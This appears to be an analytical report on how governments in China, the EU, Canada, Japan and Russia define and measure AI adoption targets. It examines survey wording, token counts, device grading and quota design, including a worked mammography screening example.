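The agent count can't be converted into an adoption rate, because one agent might serve a million customers while another runs on a single laptop. According to IThome (2026), the count comes from a report on China's AI computing power that also forecasts 197 million active agents in 2030, or about one for every seven people. If the forecast is roughly right, China can't reach 90% by giving each person their own agent, though it might if shared agents or devices count.

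The target is therefore already met if it means use of any kind of AI in the key industries, and about half met if it means people using AI apps. The enterprise figure of 40.3% comes closest to the State Council's wording because it is the only rate for agents, but it leaves out devices and households. In July, *China's digital push accelerates* (Li, 2026) quoted an industry ministry official as describing the agent industry as only "entering a strategic window" for large-scale use, which is another reason to doubt that agent use is near 70%.

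Adoption is also a poor measure of results. Xinhua cited a KPMG survey in which 88% of firms had integrated agents into their systems but only 24% were getting a return on the investment. A researcher at a state institute told Xinhua that agents are still not stable enough over long tasks for most businesses to use them in their core operations. A government could reach 70% or even 90% adoption while most firms gained nothing.

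### Tokens as an indicator

In July 2026, the National Bureau of Statistics (2026) reported that China was using hundreds of trillions of tokens a day. Token counts have some advantages over surveys. AI companies already record tokens for billing, so the counts don't rely on respondents to remember their AI use or interpret a question. District officials also can't easily fabricate token counts, although AI companies could.

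The total number of tokens used doesn't show how many people or firms use AI. Xinhua described a factory site in Nanjing, run by the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, that uses more than 9 billion tokens a day in its supply chain alone. About 11,000 sites like this would use 100 trillion tokens a day, even if nobody else in China used AI.

Total token use can also rise faster than the amount of work done, because an agent usually has to reprocess its earlier steps each time it takes a new one. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, ten steps add 10,000, but the model processes 55,000 (1,000 at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and so on). Over a hundred steps, it processes about 5 million. A move from chatbots to agents would therefore greatly increase token use even if the number of users stayed the same.

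Some cities now also have a reason to want a high token count. Wenzhou, in eastern China, is trying to use its clean electricity to build a "token industry", with a public platform that sells access to more than 100 models, according to China Information News (2026), the statistics bureau's newspaper. Chongqing, in the southwest, plans to trial "token vouchers" for companies and set up a system for monitoring token use, according to Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026). Vouchers may help small firms that couldn't otherwise afford AI. But they also make wasted tokens cheaper, so the city would learn more by reporting subsidised and unsubsidised use separately.

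### Which phone is an AI phone

Companies began selling "AI phones", "AI computers" and "AI glasses" in 2023 without agreeing on what the terms meant. Two state research institutes explained in China Electronics News (2026) that this was a problem because sellers were overusing the label and their advertising didn't match what the products could do. This is the best-documented exaggeration in China's AI figures so far, though it was aimed at customers rather than statisticians.

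In 2026 the industry ministry and other agencies introduced a national standard, GB/Z 177—2026, to grade such devices. It defines an AI terminal as a product that can actively perceive and understand, interact in several modes (such as speech and images), provide intelligent services and learn, in order to complete particular tasks. Testers look at what the device can do on its own and with help from remote servers, and at five abilities: perception, cognition, execution, memory and learning. They then assign a level:

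- L1: the device responds to commands
- L2: it works as a tool
- L3: it assists the user
- L4: it collaborates with the user

The criteria for L4 don't exist yet. The first edition covers phones and other mobile devices, computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits, speakers and headphones. It doesn't yet cover robots or most home appliances, although the State Council named both as new-generation devices.

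Officials could use the standard to define what counts toward the 70%, but they would still need to choose a minimum level. Suppose that of every 100 phones in use, 10 are at L3, 25 at L2, 40 at L1 and 25 at no level. The penetration rate is 75% if the minimum is L1, 35% if it is L2 and 10% if it is L3. Choosing L1 would meet the target, but more than half of the phones counted would only respond to commands.

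Grades may soon affect sales too. The institutes suggested that local governments could give larger trade-in subsidies for devices with higher grades. Manufacturers would then have more reason to design for the test, much as AI developers do with benchmarks. The "Z" in the standard's name marks it as guidance, so companies don't have to follow it, but a subsidy could give them a strong financial reason to.

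Separate guidelines from the NDRC and the market regulator deal with measurement. According to Huanqiu (2026), they are meant to fix unclear parameters, inconsistent methods and untraceable results. In metrology, the science of measurement, a result is traceable if an unbroken chain of comparisons connects it to an agreed reference, as when a shop's scales are checked against weights that were themselves checked against a standard kilogram. AI has few such references. Better ones would help testers agree on what a device or model can do, but they wouldn't show how many people use it.

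### Returns backed by fines

The statistics bureau can count users more directly through a form on digital technology use, which it required larger firms to complete for 2025. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Statistics (2026) published the form with instructions. It covers industry, construction, trade, hotels and restaurants, property development and services, and Beijing added a version for finance. Firms had to submit the form online by 16 March 2026, and officials then checked the data before sending them to the national bureau.

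Three of the 17 questions are about AI. Firms tick which technologies they use, such as speech recognition, text generation or machine learning. They then tick what they use AI for, from marketing to recruitment, and whether they developed the software themselves or bought it.

A firm that refuses to answer the form's questions, submits false data or destroys its records can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to 500,000 yuan in serious cases. Firms must also keep the original records behind their answers so that inspectors can check the data. Most firms have little reason to risk a fine, since their answers don't earn them money.

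Even truthful answers may not measure what the State Council had in mind. A company with face recognition at its front door can tick a box for AI, just like a company that runs its factory with agents. The form has no box for agents and no question about how many staff use AI or how often. It also leaves out small firms. The industry ministry's 30% figure for larger manufacturers may come from returns like these, but Sing Tao's report doesn't give a source.

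Some of the other data that firms submit are estimates. On a related form, shops report how much they sold with the help of digital technology, including AI. The instructions let them estimate this from the share of their staff or wage bill devoted to information technology. If the estimate is lower than the shop's online sales, it reports the online sales instead. A shop with sales of 100 million yuan, 5% of its staff in IT and online sales of 20 million yuan would get an estimate of 5 million, so it would report 20 million. The figure is a reasonable measure of digital trade, because online sales are digital, but it could easily be mistaken for a measure of what AI contributed.

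The Beijing bureau does not currently publish the results, which are only for the statistics system and relevant departments. China may therefore already have better data on larger firms' AI use than the figures in the news suggest, but outsiders can't use it to check officials' claims. In *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*, Zhu, Geng and He (2026) wrote of an "urgent need" for a statistical system for the AI industry with a clear scope and indicators.

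### Two hundred manufacturers in Hefei

The bureau's local survey teams have also asked about the effects of AI, and some of their results are public. In Hefei, home of the speech technology company iFlytek, a team surveyed 200 manufacturers of all sizes. China Information News reported that 33.7% had AI innovations of their own, averaging about five each, and that 44.0% had used AI to cut costs, by an average of 7.1%.

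This is more useful than a penetration rate because it shows what the firms gained. It also suggests that AI use in Hefei is well above the national 30%, since 44% of the firms saved money with AI and at least that many must have been using it. Hefei spent 2.17 billion yuan on AI policies in five years, so higher use there would be unsurprising.

However, the survey is too small to give exact figures. If the team chose the firms at random, the margin of error on the 44.0% is about seven percentage points either way, but the article doesn't explain how the team chose them. The 33.7% can't be a share of all 200 firms, because 67 of 200 is 33.5% and 68 is 34.0%. Some firms probably didn't answer that question.

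A second survey, in Qingdao, was based on interviews with 160 residents and "several" medical institutions about AI in health care. Half of the institutions had adopted AI, and of these, 60% used it to direct patients to the right department and 20% used it to organise medical records. These percentages mean little with so small a sample. They are consistent with ten institutions, five of them using AI, so "20%" may refer to a single hospital. Both articles were also written to show local success, and their headlines reflect this. A national survey with the Hefei questions, a random sample and a published method would be far more informative.

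### From the State Council to Chongqing

Provinces have adapted the national target in different ways. Fujian copied both percentages, according to GMT8 Press' *Fujian* (2025). Hunan Provincial People's Government's *The Implementation Plan for Implementing the State Council's "Artificial Intelligence+" Action* (2025) includes a penetration rate and also calls for about 50 industry models and 200 typical uses by 2027.

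In its action plan of December 2025, Chongqing aimed for a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and more than 80% by 2027. In July 2026 the city published a five-year plan with a table of 13 indicators. Nine of them have both a 2025 figure and a 2030 goal. For example, the city had 392 AI companies in 2025 and aims to have 1,000 by 2030. The penetration rate has a 2030 goal of 90%, but only a dash in place of a 2025 figure.

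By then, Chongqing was five months from the deadline for its 70% target and had not published a baseline. Perhaps it had an internal estimate, or was waiting for a national definition, since the plan promises to monitor key AI indicators "in line with national arrangements". Without a published baseline, residents won't be able to tell whether a later figure of, say, 72% reflects a year of progress or a new way of counting.

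The table also classes the penetration rate as "anticipatory", meaning that Chongqing expects to reach it but isn't bound to. Only two indicators are binding, and both concern content: the share of illegal information in training data and the share of model outputs that pass inspection.

Other provinces chose goals that are easier to count. Shanghai aims to reach at least 10 million each of AI computers, AI phones and newer AI devices by 2027, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市智能终端产业高质量发展行动方案* (2025). Zhejiang and Shandong set revenue goals for companies that make AI devices (China Electronics News, 2026). Inspectors can check such goals fairly easily against factories' production and sales records, but the goals measure what companies make and sell rather than how widely people in China use AI. For example, a phone made in Shanghai and sold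 in Brazil could count toward Shanghai's goal without bringing China closer to 70%.

The central government also passes the policy down through the companies it owns. In 2025 the commission that oversees central state firms published a list of 40 high-value uses of AI and called integrating AI with the economy a "compulsory course", according to Economic Daily's *From “Bonsai-Style” Pilots to “Rainforest-Scale” Applications* (2025). The same commission was one of eight bodies behind the industry ministry (MIIT)'s *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission's *Implementation Opinions* contains a separate plan for power and energy companies.

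When Chongqing appraises state firms, it counts AI investment booked as research spending as if it were profit, according to a January 2026 report in China Electronics News. If a firm would have earned 120 million yuan but spends 20 million on AI research, its profit falls to 100 million. The appraisers still credit it with 120 million, so the investment doesn't lower its score. Managers might also be tempted to describe an ordinary software upgrade as AI research, which would raise the score at no cost to the firm.

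### What is known about inflated reporting

None of this is evidence that officials have falsified AI adoption figures. China's old air-quality readings and the research on autocracies' GDP concern other statistics, though they are good reasons to check the AI figures. The documented exaggeration in AI is in how companies labelled their devices. The problems found so far with adoption rates are missing definitions, unnamed surveys and denominators that change in translation, all of which can make a figure misleading even if nobody lied.

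Officials also seem to have less incentive to lie about this target than they did about air quality. Superiors can't easily hold officials to an anticipatory indicator with no agreed definition, so officials gain little by faking it. This could change if the NDRC defines the rate and superiors start comparing provinces. Researchers could then look for local results that bunch just above 70%, as England's ambulance times did just below eight minutes. They would need figures for cities or counties, because about 30 provinces are too few to show a clear pattern.

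### The case for a vague target

Some analysts think it is a mistake to read the 70% as a measurable target. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati described the percentages as aspirations meant to show officials and companies where the central government wants them to focus. More detailed goals can follow in sector and provincial plans. The United States Studies Centre likewise noted that the tight deadline gives institutions a reason to start AI projects now.

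A vague target also leaves room for the technology to change. When the State Council published its policy in August 2025, few people had used an agent. In early 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw set off a craze in China, and large technology companies soon released their own. A definition written in 2025 might have excluded these products, or committed provinces to buying something that was obsolete a year later. Vagueness may also reduce gaming, much as Bevan and Hood hoped unpredictable monitoring would.

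These are good reasons not to fix every detail in advance, and the policy has clearly worked as a signal, since provinces adopted it within months. But the missing details become a problem when officials want to use the 70% figure as evidence of success. Arcesati asked how anyone would know if the plan had worked, and suggested that output per worker in each industry would be a better sign than the number of robots deployed. Productivity responds slowly and has many other causes, so it can't replace an adoption rate in 2027. But it would be a useful check on one, especially if reported AI use doubled and output per worker barely moved.

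The NDRC could keep most of the flexibility by publishing several rates under fixed definitions, such as the share of adults who use an agent each week, the share of firms with an agent in regular use, and the share of phones in use at L2 or above. It could add new definitions as products change and keep the old ones. For larger firms, it could start with the returns the statistics bureau already collects and add a question about agents to the next form.

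## Adoption targets measured by official surveys: the European Union, Canada and Japan

China's statistics bureau asks larger firms whether they use AI but does not publish the results. The EU and Canada also survey businesses, and they publish both the questions and the results, so their adoption figures are easier to check than China's. However, the EU's target requires less AI than it seems to. Japan's government drafted a target for how many people should use generative AI, then adopted a plan that left out the numbers.

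### The EU's 75% target and the word "or"

The European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2022/2481* (2022) set digital targets for 2030 under the Digital Decade programme. One target is for at least 75% of EU enterprises to use cloud computing, big data "and/or" AI, as IEU Monitoring puts it, so a firm counts if it uses any one of the three. Cloud computing means renting software or computing power over the internet, and big data here means analysing very large datasets.

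Not every official text has this wording. One by the European Commission joins the three technologies with "and", which would make the target far harder to meet. IEU Monitoring also gives an older projection of what would happen by 2030 without further investment: 66% of businesses would use cloud computing, 34% big data and 20% AI. The projection doesn't specify how much the three groups overlap, but it still limits the possible results:

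| A firm counts if it uses | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate | Rate if the three are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0% | 20% | 4% |
| At least one | 66% | 100% | 82% |

In practice, a firm that uses one of these technologies is more likely to use the others, so the true rate would probably be above 4% under "and" and below 82% under "or". The EU would miss its target by at least 55 points if firms had to use all of the technologies, but it might meet the target with no extra effort if using one were enough.

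The EU could reach its 75% target without any firm using AI, if enough firms kept their accounts in the cloud. The target is a reasonable measure of whether businesses are going digital, which was the law's purpose. But it isn't a target for AI adoption, and an official who cites it as one is promising something the law doesn't require.

### What Eurostat counts

Under the law, the Commission chooses the indicators and is supposed to rely largely on official statistics. National statistical offices ask firms a common set of questions each year, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, combines the answers. The AI question lists technologies such as speech recognition, image recognition, text generation and machine learning. A firm that uses at least one of them counts as an AI user.

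By this measure, 8.0% of EU enterprises used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. AI use therefore reached the level projected for 2030 five years early. If it kept growing by 6.5 points a year, it would reach 52.5% in 2030, well short of 75%.

Eurostat's rates leave out firms with fewer than ten people. These microenterprises make up about 94% of EU businesses, and AI use rises steeply with firm size. In 2025 the rate was 17% for firms with 10 to 49 people, 30% for those with 50 to 249 and 55% for larger ones. If 8% of microenterprises used AI, the rate for all EU firms would be under 9%, compared with 20% for firms with ten or more people.

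The law counts microenterprises as small businesses, but it also states that its definitions don't set a precedent for the indicators, so the Commission can use a survey that leaves microenterprises out. Excluding them is practical because very small firms have little time for questionnaires. With them excluded, "20% of EU enterprises" means 20% of the largest 6%.

The target applies to the EU as a whole. Governments that make too little progress have to propose changes to their national plans and discuss them with the Commission, but they are not fined. The lack of fines may slow progress toward the target, but it also leaves governments little reason to distort the figures.

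The law required the Commission to review the targets and their definitions by June 2026. A separate figure for AI would be useful, because Eurostat already collects the data.

### Canada's 12%

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) aims to raise business adoption of AI from "12% today to 60% by 2034". Unlike the EU's target, it covers only AI. Adoption would have to rise by about 5.3 percentage points a year for nine years to meet the target.

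The baseline comes from Statistics Canada. In the second quarter of 2025, 12.2% of businesses reported using AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months, according to New Space Economy. The rate had been 6.1% a year earlier, so another year of growth at that pace would put Canada ahead of schedule. But only 14.5% of businesses intended to use AI by mid-2026, which suggested slower growth.

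Each part of Canada's survey question affects the measured adoption rate. The phrase "to produce goods or deliver services" excludes a furniture maker that uses AI only for bookkeeping. The 12-month window includes firms that used AI very little. The US Census Bureau asks about the last two weeks, so a firm that uses AI on one day every three months would always count in Canada but only about 15% of the time in the United States.

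The strategy also states that about 8% of small and medium-sized businesses have adopted AI. This figure and the 12% must differ in their date, their definition or the firms they cover. Small and medium-sized businesses make up more than 99% of Canadian employers, so if 8% of them used AI, the overall rate could not exceed 8.9% even if every large company used it too. If the government later reports progress for small businesses, it will need to specify which survey it is using.

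The strategy compares the 8% with 18% in France, 26% in Germany and 29 to 42% in the leading Nordic countries. The European figures appear to be Eurostat's, which include large companies but exclude firms with fewer than ten people. This comparison exaggerates the gap, though Canada may well be behind.

### How far a new question could take Canada

Canada's survey question on AI use is similar to the one the US Census Bureau dropped in November 2025. The broader replacement, which covers AI use in any business function, raised the measured US rate from about 10% to 17%. The same change by Statistics Canada could raise Canada's measured rate too.

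Adding seven points to any Canadian rate would be too crude, because the effect of new wording depends on how many firms already answer yes. Odds are a better guide. In the US, the odds of a yes rose from 10:90 to 17:83, or by a factor of 1.84. If the same factor held in Canada, the change would have these effects:

| Rate with the current question | Rate with the broader question | Gain |
|---|---|---|
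| 12% | 20% | 8 points |
| 30% | 44% | 14 points |
| 45% | 60% | 15 points |

Changing the survey question today would close a sixth of the gap to Canada's target, or about a year and a half of the growth Canada needs. A later change could matter more. If 45% of businesses were using AI in production, Canada would be 15 points short of its target under the current question but would meet it under the new one.

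The factor may fall below 1.84 as AI spreads into production, because fewer firms may then use it only in the office and the new wording would add less. But even half the effect would noticeably change a headline adoption figure.

The size cut-off could also change. If three-quarters of Canadian firms had fewer than ten employees and 10% of them used AI, compared with 18% of the others, the overall rate would be 12%. Using Eurostat's cut-off, which excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, would raise the rate to 18%, and also using the broader question would raise it to about 29%. Together, these changes would move Canada more than a third of the way from 12% to 60% without any more businesses using AI.

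Each change could be sensible. The broader question is arguably better, since using AI to handle invoices should count as using AI. Statistics Canada could keep the target meaningful by asking a random half of the sample the old question and the other half the new one for a survey or two. The difference between the halves would show how much the wording affects the results in Canada, and the government could adjust the target to match.

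### Japan's missing percentages

In early December 2025, Japanese news agencies obtained a draft of the country's first national AI plan. Jiji Press' *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* reported that the draft aimed to raise AI use among the public to 50% and eventually to 80%. Kyodo News' *Japan aims to raise usage of AI to 80%* (2025) specified that the targets referred to individuals' use of generative AI, which was around 25% in fiscal 2024. TRT World gave the baseline as 26.7%, compared with 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China. None of the reports gave a deadline for either target.

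The 26.7% comes from a questionnaire by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. According to Cabinet Office slides on AI policy from July 2026, it is the share of people who have ever used generative AI. That is an odd baseline for a target, because the share of people who have ever done something hardly ever falls. If 10% of the population tried a chatbot each year and half of them gave up at once, 50% would have used one after five years, enough to meet the first step of Japan's target, but only 25% would still be using one.

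The ministry's figure almost tripled, from 9.1% the year before to 26.7%. But the slides describe the 9.1% as people who use generative AI and the 26.7% as people who have used it. If the survey questions differed in the same way, some of the increase came from the wording.

Japan's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE BASIC PLAN* (Cabinet Office, 2025), which the Cabinet adopted on 23 December, omits the 50% and 80% figures. The version that the press saw included them but gave no clear measure. The adopted plan aims for "a society where AI is used routinely" and promises to "set appropriate benchmarks and conduct monitoring". Two drafts that the government published also omit the percentages. The earlier draft promised only to follow up on the plan's progress, and the later one added the sentence about benchmarks.

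The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE BASIC PLAN* followed in July 2026. It aims for "almost all citizens" to use AI routinely and repeats the promise of benchmarks. This is more ambitious than 80%, and routine use is a better standard than having ever used AI. But without a percentage or a definition of routine use, nobody can tell whether Japan has achieved the aim.

The plan also states that the gap in AI use between Japan and other growing countries had widened by 2025. In the ministry's surveys, the gap with the United States in generative AI use did grow, from 37 to 42 percentage points, but the American rate fell from five times the Japanese rate to 2.6 times. Both comparisons accurately describe the same survey data, and a government that wants to show urgency will naturally choose the percentage-point gap.

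### Was Japan already past 50%?

In February 2026, two months after the Cabinet dropped the percentages, a survey for a government consumer commission found that 55% of people aged ten and over used generative AI, according to the Japanese news article *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成 AI調査* (2026). If the figure is right, Japan had already reached the first step of the draft target.

The survey's organisers first screened 30,001 people online, which is probably where the 55% comes from. They then questioned 1,442 users in more detail, with 103 men and 103 women from each of seven age groups. About 70% of them used generative AI at least once a week. This suggests that roughly 39% of people were weekly users, but this figure is only a guide because the equal age groups don't match the real mix of users.

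If the 30,001 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points, but an online survey misses people who are offline, however many people it asks. If 15% of the population is offline and doesn't use AI, 55% of people online is about 47% of the whole population, and Japan is still below the first step. People who answer online surveys may also be keener on technology than other internet users, in which case the true figure would be even lower.

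The ministry's international questionnaire produced much higher adoption rates than official surveys. In the questionnaire, 90.3% of German companies and 90.6% of American ones reported using generative AI in their work. Official surveys, which also count other kinds of AI, put use at 26% of German firms and 17 to 20% of American ones. The questionnaire may have reached mostly large companies or counted any use by any employee. Either way, its international comparisons are a poor basis for a target.

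Microsoft's estimates, based on usage data, put Japan ahead of China, while the ministry's questionnaire puts it far behind. Microsoft estimated that 22.5% of Japan's population used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 16.4% in China and 31.3% in the United States. Microsoft may have little data on the use of Chinese apps, and an online questionnaire in China may miss much of the rural population.

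### Why statistical offices get better figures

Official business surveys avoid some of these problems because they choose a random sample from a register of firms, so firms can't volunteer and their views on AI don't affect their chance of selection. With 10,000 replies and a true rate of 12%, the result will usually be within 0.6 percentage points of that rate, whether the country has a million firms or ten million.

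Random selection prevents bias only if enough of the selected firms reply. Suppose 12% of firms use AI, and 60% of these answer the survey but only 40% of the others do. The measured rate would be 17%. Statistical offices can correct part of this error by giving more weight to the kinds of firms that replied less, such as small ones. They can't fully correct it if, among firms of the same size and industry, those that use AI reply more often.

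The law also gives statistical offices some protection from ministers. EU law requires them to be professionally independent, and since 2017 Canada's Statistics Act has put the Chief Statistician in charge of methods. A minister who wants a higher AI figure can't simply order a broader survey question. The government still sets the office's budget, and it can choose which of several official figures to quote in a strategy.

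Published questionnaires are perhaps the most useful safeguard. Without them, readers might have mistaken the jump in the American rate for a sudden boom. They also show that the EU, Canadian and American figures measure different things.

### Hidden use, shallow use and late results

One person usually answers the survey for the whole business, and that person may not know whether colleagues are using AI. In the United States, more firms have staff who use AI than have formally adopted it, and the same may be true in Canada. According to the Canadian government's strategy, 37% of individuals use AI, three times the rate for businesses, though some of that use is at home or at school.

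Employees' hidden use of AI could make a target easier to reach without any new use. If an employer finds out that staff already use chatbots and buys them a company licence, it becomes an adopter. That may be real progress, since the company can now train staff and protect its data. But the work itself might not change much, so the productivity gains a government expects from new adopters might not follow.

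Like China's form, the Canadian question doesn't measure how much a firm uses AI. The government acknowledges in its strategy that "deeper, confident integration" hasn't happened yet, but the 60% target doesn't require it.

Another Digital Decade target is meant to measure depth of adoption. More than 90% of small and medium-sized businesses should reach a basic level of "digital intensity", a score based on how many technologies from a list a firm uses. IEU Monitoring put the share at 69%. The score is a better measure than a single yes-or-no question, but a firm that uses ten technologies a little still scores higher than one that depends on two.

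A simpler measure would be the share of staff who use AI in a normal week. A manager could only estimate it, but even three broad ranges, such as under 10%, 10 to 50% and over 50%, would distinguish firms that are trialling AI from those that have changed how they work.

The results are also old by the time anyone uses them. Canada's strategy came out in 2026, but its "12% today" described the year to mid-2025. Eurostat surveys firms early in the year and publishes the AI figures in December or January, so in early December 2026 the latest EU rate was more than a year and a half old. If AI use was still growing by 6.5 points a year, the true rate by then was about 10 points higher than the published 20%.

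Late survey results are a bigger problem for steering toward a 2030 or 2034 target than for judging whether it was met. A government that introduces a subsidy in January might wait two years for data on its effect, and may have renewed the subsidy by then. Faster results are possible, since the US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. But frequent surveys have to be short, which leaves less room for questions about how deeply businesses use AI. A statistical office could ask a quick AI question every quarter and send out a longer questionnaire once a year.

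### Is adoption worth targeting?

Even full adoption would be a poor goal if using AI did little for businesses. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's editorial *We Should Not Care So Much About AI Adoption Rates* (2026) calls Canada's 60% adoption goal "a target made for the headlines". It objects to the suggestion that productivity and jobs will grow once enough businesses have adopted AI.

The government answers that people can't benefit from AI until they use it. Its strategy "asserts that adoption will drive AI’s benefits for Canadians". "Asserts" is fair, because adoption is necessary for most of the benefits but doesn't guarantee them. A country where 12% of businesses use AI can't get much from it, however well they use it, while a country at 60% might get a lot or very little.

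The strategy does include goals for results, aiming to help create up to 250,000 jobs through AI adoption by 2031 and to support a 3% increase in GDP. If the whole 3% came from the additional 48% of businesses in the adoption target, and these were of average size, each would have to raise its output by about 6%, a figure economists could check. The required gain would be smaller if AI also improved results at firms that already use it, or if the new adopters were larger than average.

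A 3% rise in GDP wouldn't prove that the strategy had worked. The government also cites forecasts that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3 to 1.1% a year even without the strategy, or by 2.7 to 10.3% over nine years. Canada could therefore get most or all of the promised gain anyway. Adoption responds sooner than GDP and is easier to connect to a particular training course or subsidy.

Much of the disagreement is about why businesses aren't using AI. *Canada's new AI strategy is ambitious and the hard part starts now* cites a Statistics Canada finding that 78% of businesses with no plans to adopt AI consider it irrelevant to what they do. If every business outside the 14.5% with plans had no plans to adopt AI, about two-thirds of all businesses would consider it irrelevant. The true share is probably lower, since some firms are undecided. But if it is close to two-thirds, Canada can't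 reach 60% adoption without changing many owners' minds.

The Canadian government thinks the main obstacles are low trust and a lack of knowledge. Canada ranked 44th of 47 countries for AI training and literacy and 42nd for trust in a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, and only 24% of Canadians reported any AI training. On this view, many owners call AI irrelevant because they don't know what it can do, and a target is worthwhile because it pushes officials to reach them. AI has also improved so quickly that an owner who tried it in 2024 and found no use for it might find one now.

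But some owners are surely right. A roofing company with four employees may have little paperwork. If officials subsidise AI licences to raise the adoption rate, firms like this are the easiest to turn into adopters in the statistics, because they can accept a licence and use it once. They would then count toward the 60% for the next 12 months, even if they never used it again.

Canada could find out which explanation is more common by offering free training to a random group of interested small businesses a year before the rest. If owners who had called AI irrelevant were still paying for it a year later, that would support the government's view. If most had stopped, the adoption target would be encouraging spending that the businesses don't think is worthwhile.

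## Russia's AI performance indicators for ministries

In 2026, Russia began judging 20 federal bodies on set AI indicators, which cover both their own work and the industries they oversee. This holds named ministries responsible, whereas Canada's and the EU's adoption targets cover businesses in general, so no particular official is accountable if a firm doesn't use AI.

A government subcommittee headed by Dmitry Grigorenko, then a deputy prime minister, approved the first indicators by mid-April. The newspaper Izvestia saw examples for three ministries, which Finmarket's *Ведомствам установят нормативы по внедрению нейросетей* (2026) summarises:

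| Ministry | Indicator | Start of 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Mammograms processed with AI | 30% | 50% |
| Health | Chest X-rays processed with AI | 10% | 25% |
| Health | CT scans processed with AI | 15% | 25% |
| Industry | Machine-building firms with computer vision | not given | 17.8% |
| Industry | Chemical firms with AI decision support | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Transport | Overweight or oversized trucks caught with AI | 0% | 5% |
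| Transport | Passengers on driverless trams | not given | up 550% |

The indicators that apply to every government body include the number of staff with access to generative AI, the share of organisations in the sector that use AI, staff satisfaction and an index of AI adoption.

These quotas are far more specific than China's 70%, but some are still hard to interpret. If the truck quota means 5% of the offending trucks that inspectors catch, the ministry could reach it by reducing the number caught without AI. If it means 5% of all offending trucks on the road, nobody knows the total. The tram figure would rise if an existing line switched from drivers to autopilot, even if nobody travelled more.

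The industry quotas can be compared with independent data from the Higher School of Economics (2026), a Moscow university, which reports that 4.8% of the organisations surveyed use AI, rising to 14.9% among those with more than 500 staff. The industry ministry wants 17.8% of machine builders to have computer vision, which is only one kind of AI. Machine builders may well be more likely than other organisations to use AI, but the ministry may also be counting a narrower group of firms.

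### Half of all mammograms

Breast cancer screening is the clearest example of a quota's limits, because the quota counts X-ray images that AI has processed, whatever the doctor does with the result. The software marks suspicious areas on the image, and a doctor decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said in November that a specialist has the final word in every case, according to the Moskva news agency (2026).

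Suppose that a hospital takes 100,000 mammograms a year and that 600 of the women have cancer. It could use AI in several ways:

| How the hospital uses AI | Images processed | Cancers found | False alarms | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 450 | 3,550 | 0 |
| Runs it after the doctor has signed off | 50% | 450 | 3,550 | 0 |
| Calls back every woman it flags | 50% | 475 | 7,000 | 3,475 |
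| Doctors weigh its findings against their own | 50% | 470 | 3,550 | 100 |
| The same, but only for difficult images | 20% | 465 | 3,550 | 75 |

A hospital that runs the software after the doctor has signed off meets the quota without helping any patients. A hospital that calls back every flagged woman finds 25 more cancers than it would without AI, but also gives false alarms to 3,450 more healthy women. A hospital that uses AI only for difficult images finds 15 more cancers with no extra false alarms, but misses the quota by 30 points.

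The health ministry could tell these hospitals apart with a few more figures. Computer logs should record whether the AI result arrived before the doctor signed off and whether the doctor opened it. Biopsies show which of the women called back had cancer. Cancers that both the doctor and the software missed are harder to count, because they are diagnosed only later, often between screenings. To count them, the ministry would have to match screening records with cancer registrations.

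Counting changed decisions wouldn't be enough by itself. The hospital that calls back every flagged woman has by far the most changed decisions, and if the ministry rewarded that number, other hospitals would have a reason to do the same.

The Russian telemedicine site jtelemed.ru (2026) reported that researchers in Sweden have collected much of this data in MASAI, a randomised trial with over 100,000 participants. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers et al., 2026) found that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Women in the AI group also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, though this difference could be due to chance.

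The trial is good evidence that AI can help, but Russian hospitals may use different software or use the same software differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that strong model performance in medicine has not consistently led to clinical benefits. As Russia expands its use of AI, it could run its own test cheaply by choosing at random which hospitals get the software first.

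### "Almost double" the detection

Officials have so far reported mostly volumes and unexplained improvements. Mishustin said almost a quarter of chest CT and X-ray examinations used "elements" of AI, which is close to the 25% quotas. But his figure combines two types of examination that have separate quotas, so it doesn't show how close each rate is to its quota. If a hospital used AI for 18 of 80 chest X-rays and 6 of 20 CT scans, the combined rate would be 24%, but the rates would be 22.5% for X-rays and 30% for CT scans.

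Health Minister Mikhail Murashko said on 26 November that doctors use AI in more than 2 million diagnostic examinations a month (RIA Novosti, 2026). This figure does not measure whether the AI helped anyone.

The same day, Vedomosti (2026) reported Murashko's claim that AI almost doubles the detection of breast disease. Sergei Prokopenko, a radiologist at a Moscow cancer institute, put the sensitivity of screening at 80 to 85% for women in their forties and up to 90% for older women, according to the Pskov news site PLN (2026). If doctors already find 80% of cancers, even perfect software could increase the number found by only 25%, or by 11% if they already find 90%. Murashko therefore can't have meant that doctors using AI find almost twice as many cancers in the same women.

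Murashko may have been counting benign conditions as well, or comparing different years. Prokopenko said the number of breast cancers caught at the earliest stages had almost doubled in ten years. Anyone who simply compares figures from before and after AI was introduced could therefore mistake the effects of better scanners and more screening for the effects of AI.

On 4 December Vedomosti reported another claim by Murashko, that AI improves the quality of diagnosis by 20% or more. The meaning of "quality" matters here too. If doctors are right 90% of the time, a 20% improvement can't mean that they are right 20% more often, because that would be 108% of the time. It could mean that they make 20% fewer mistakes, which would raise their accuracy to 92%.

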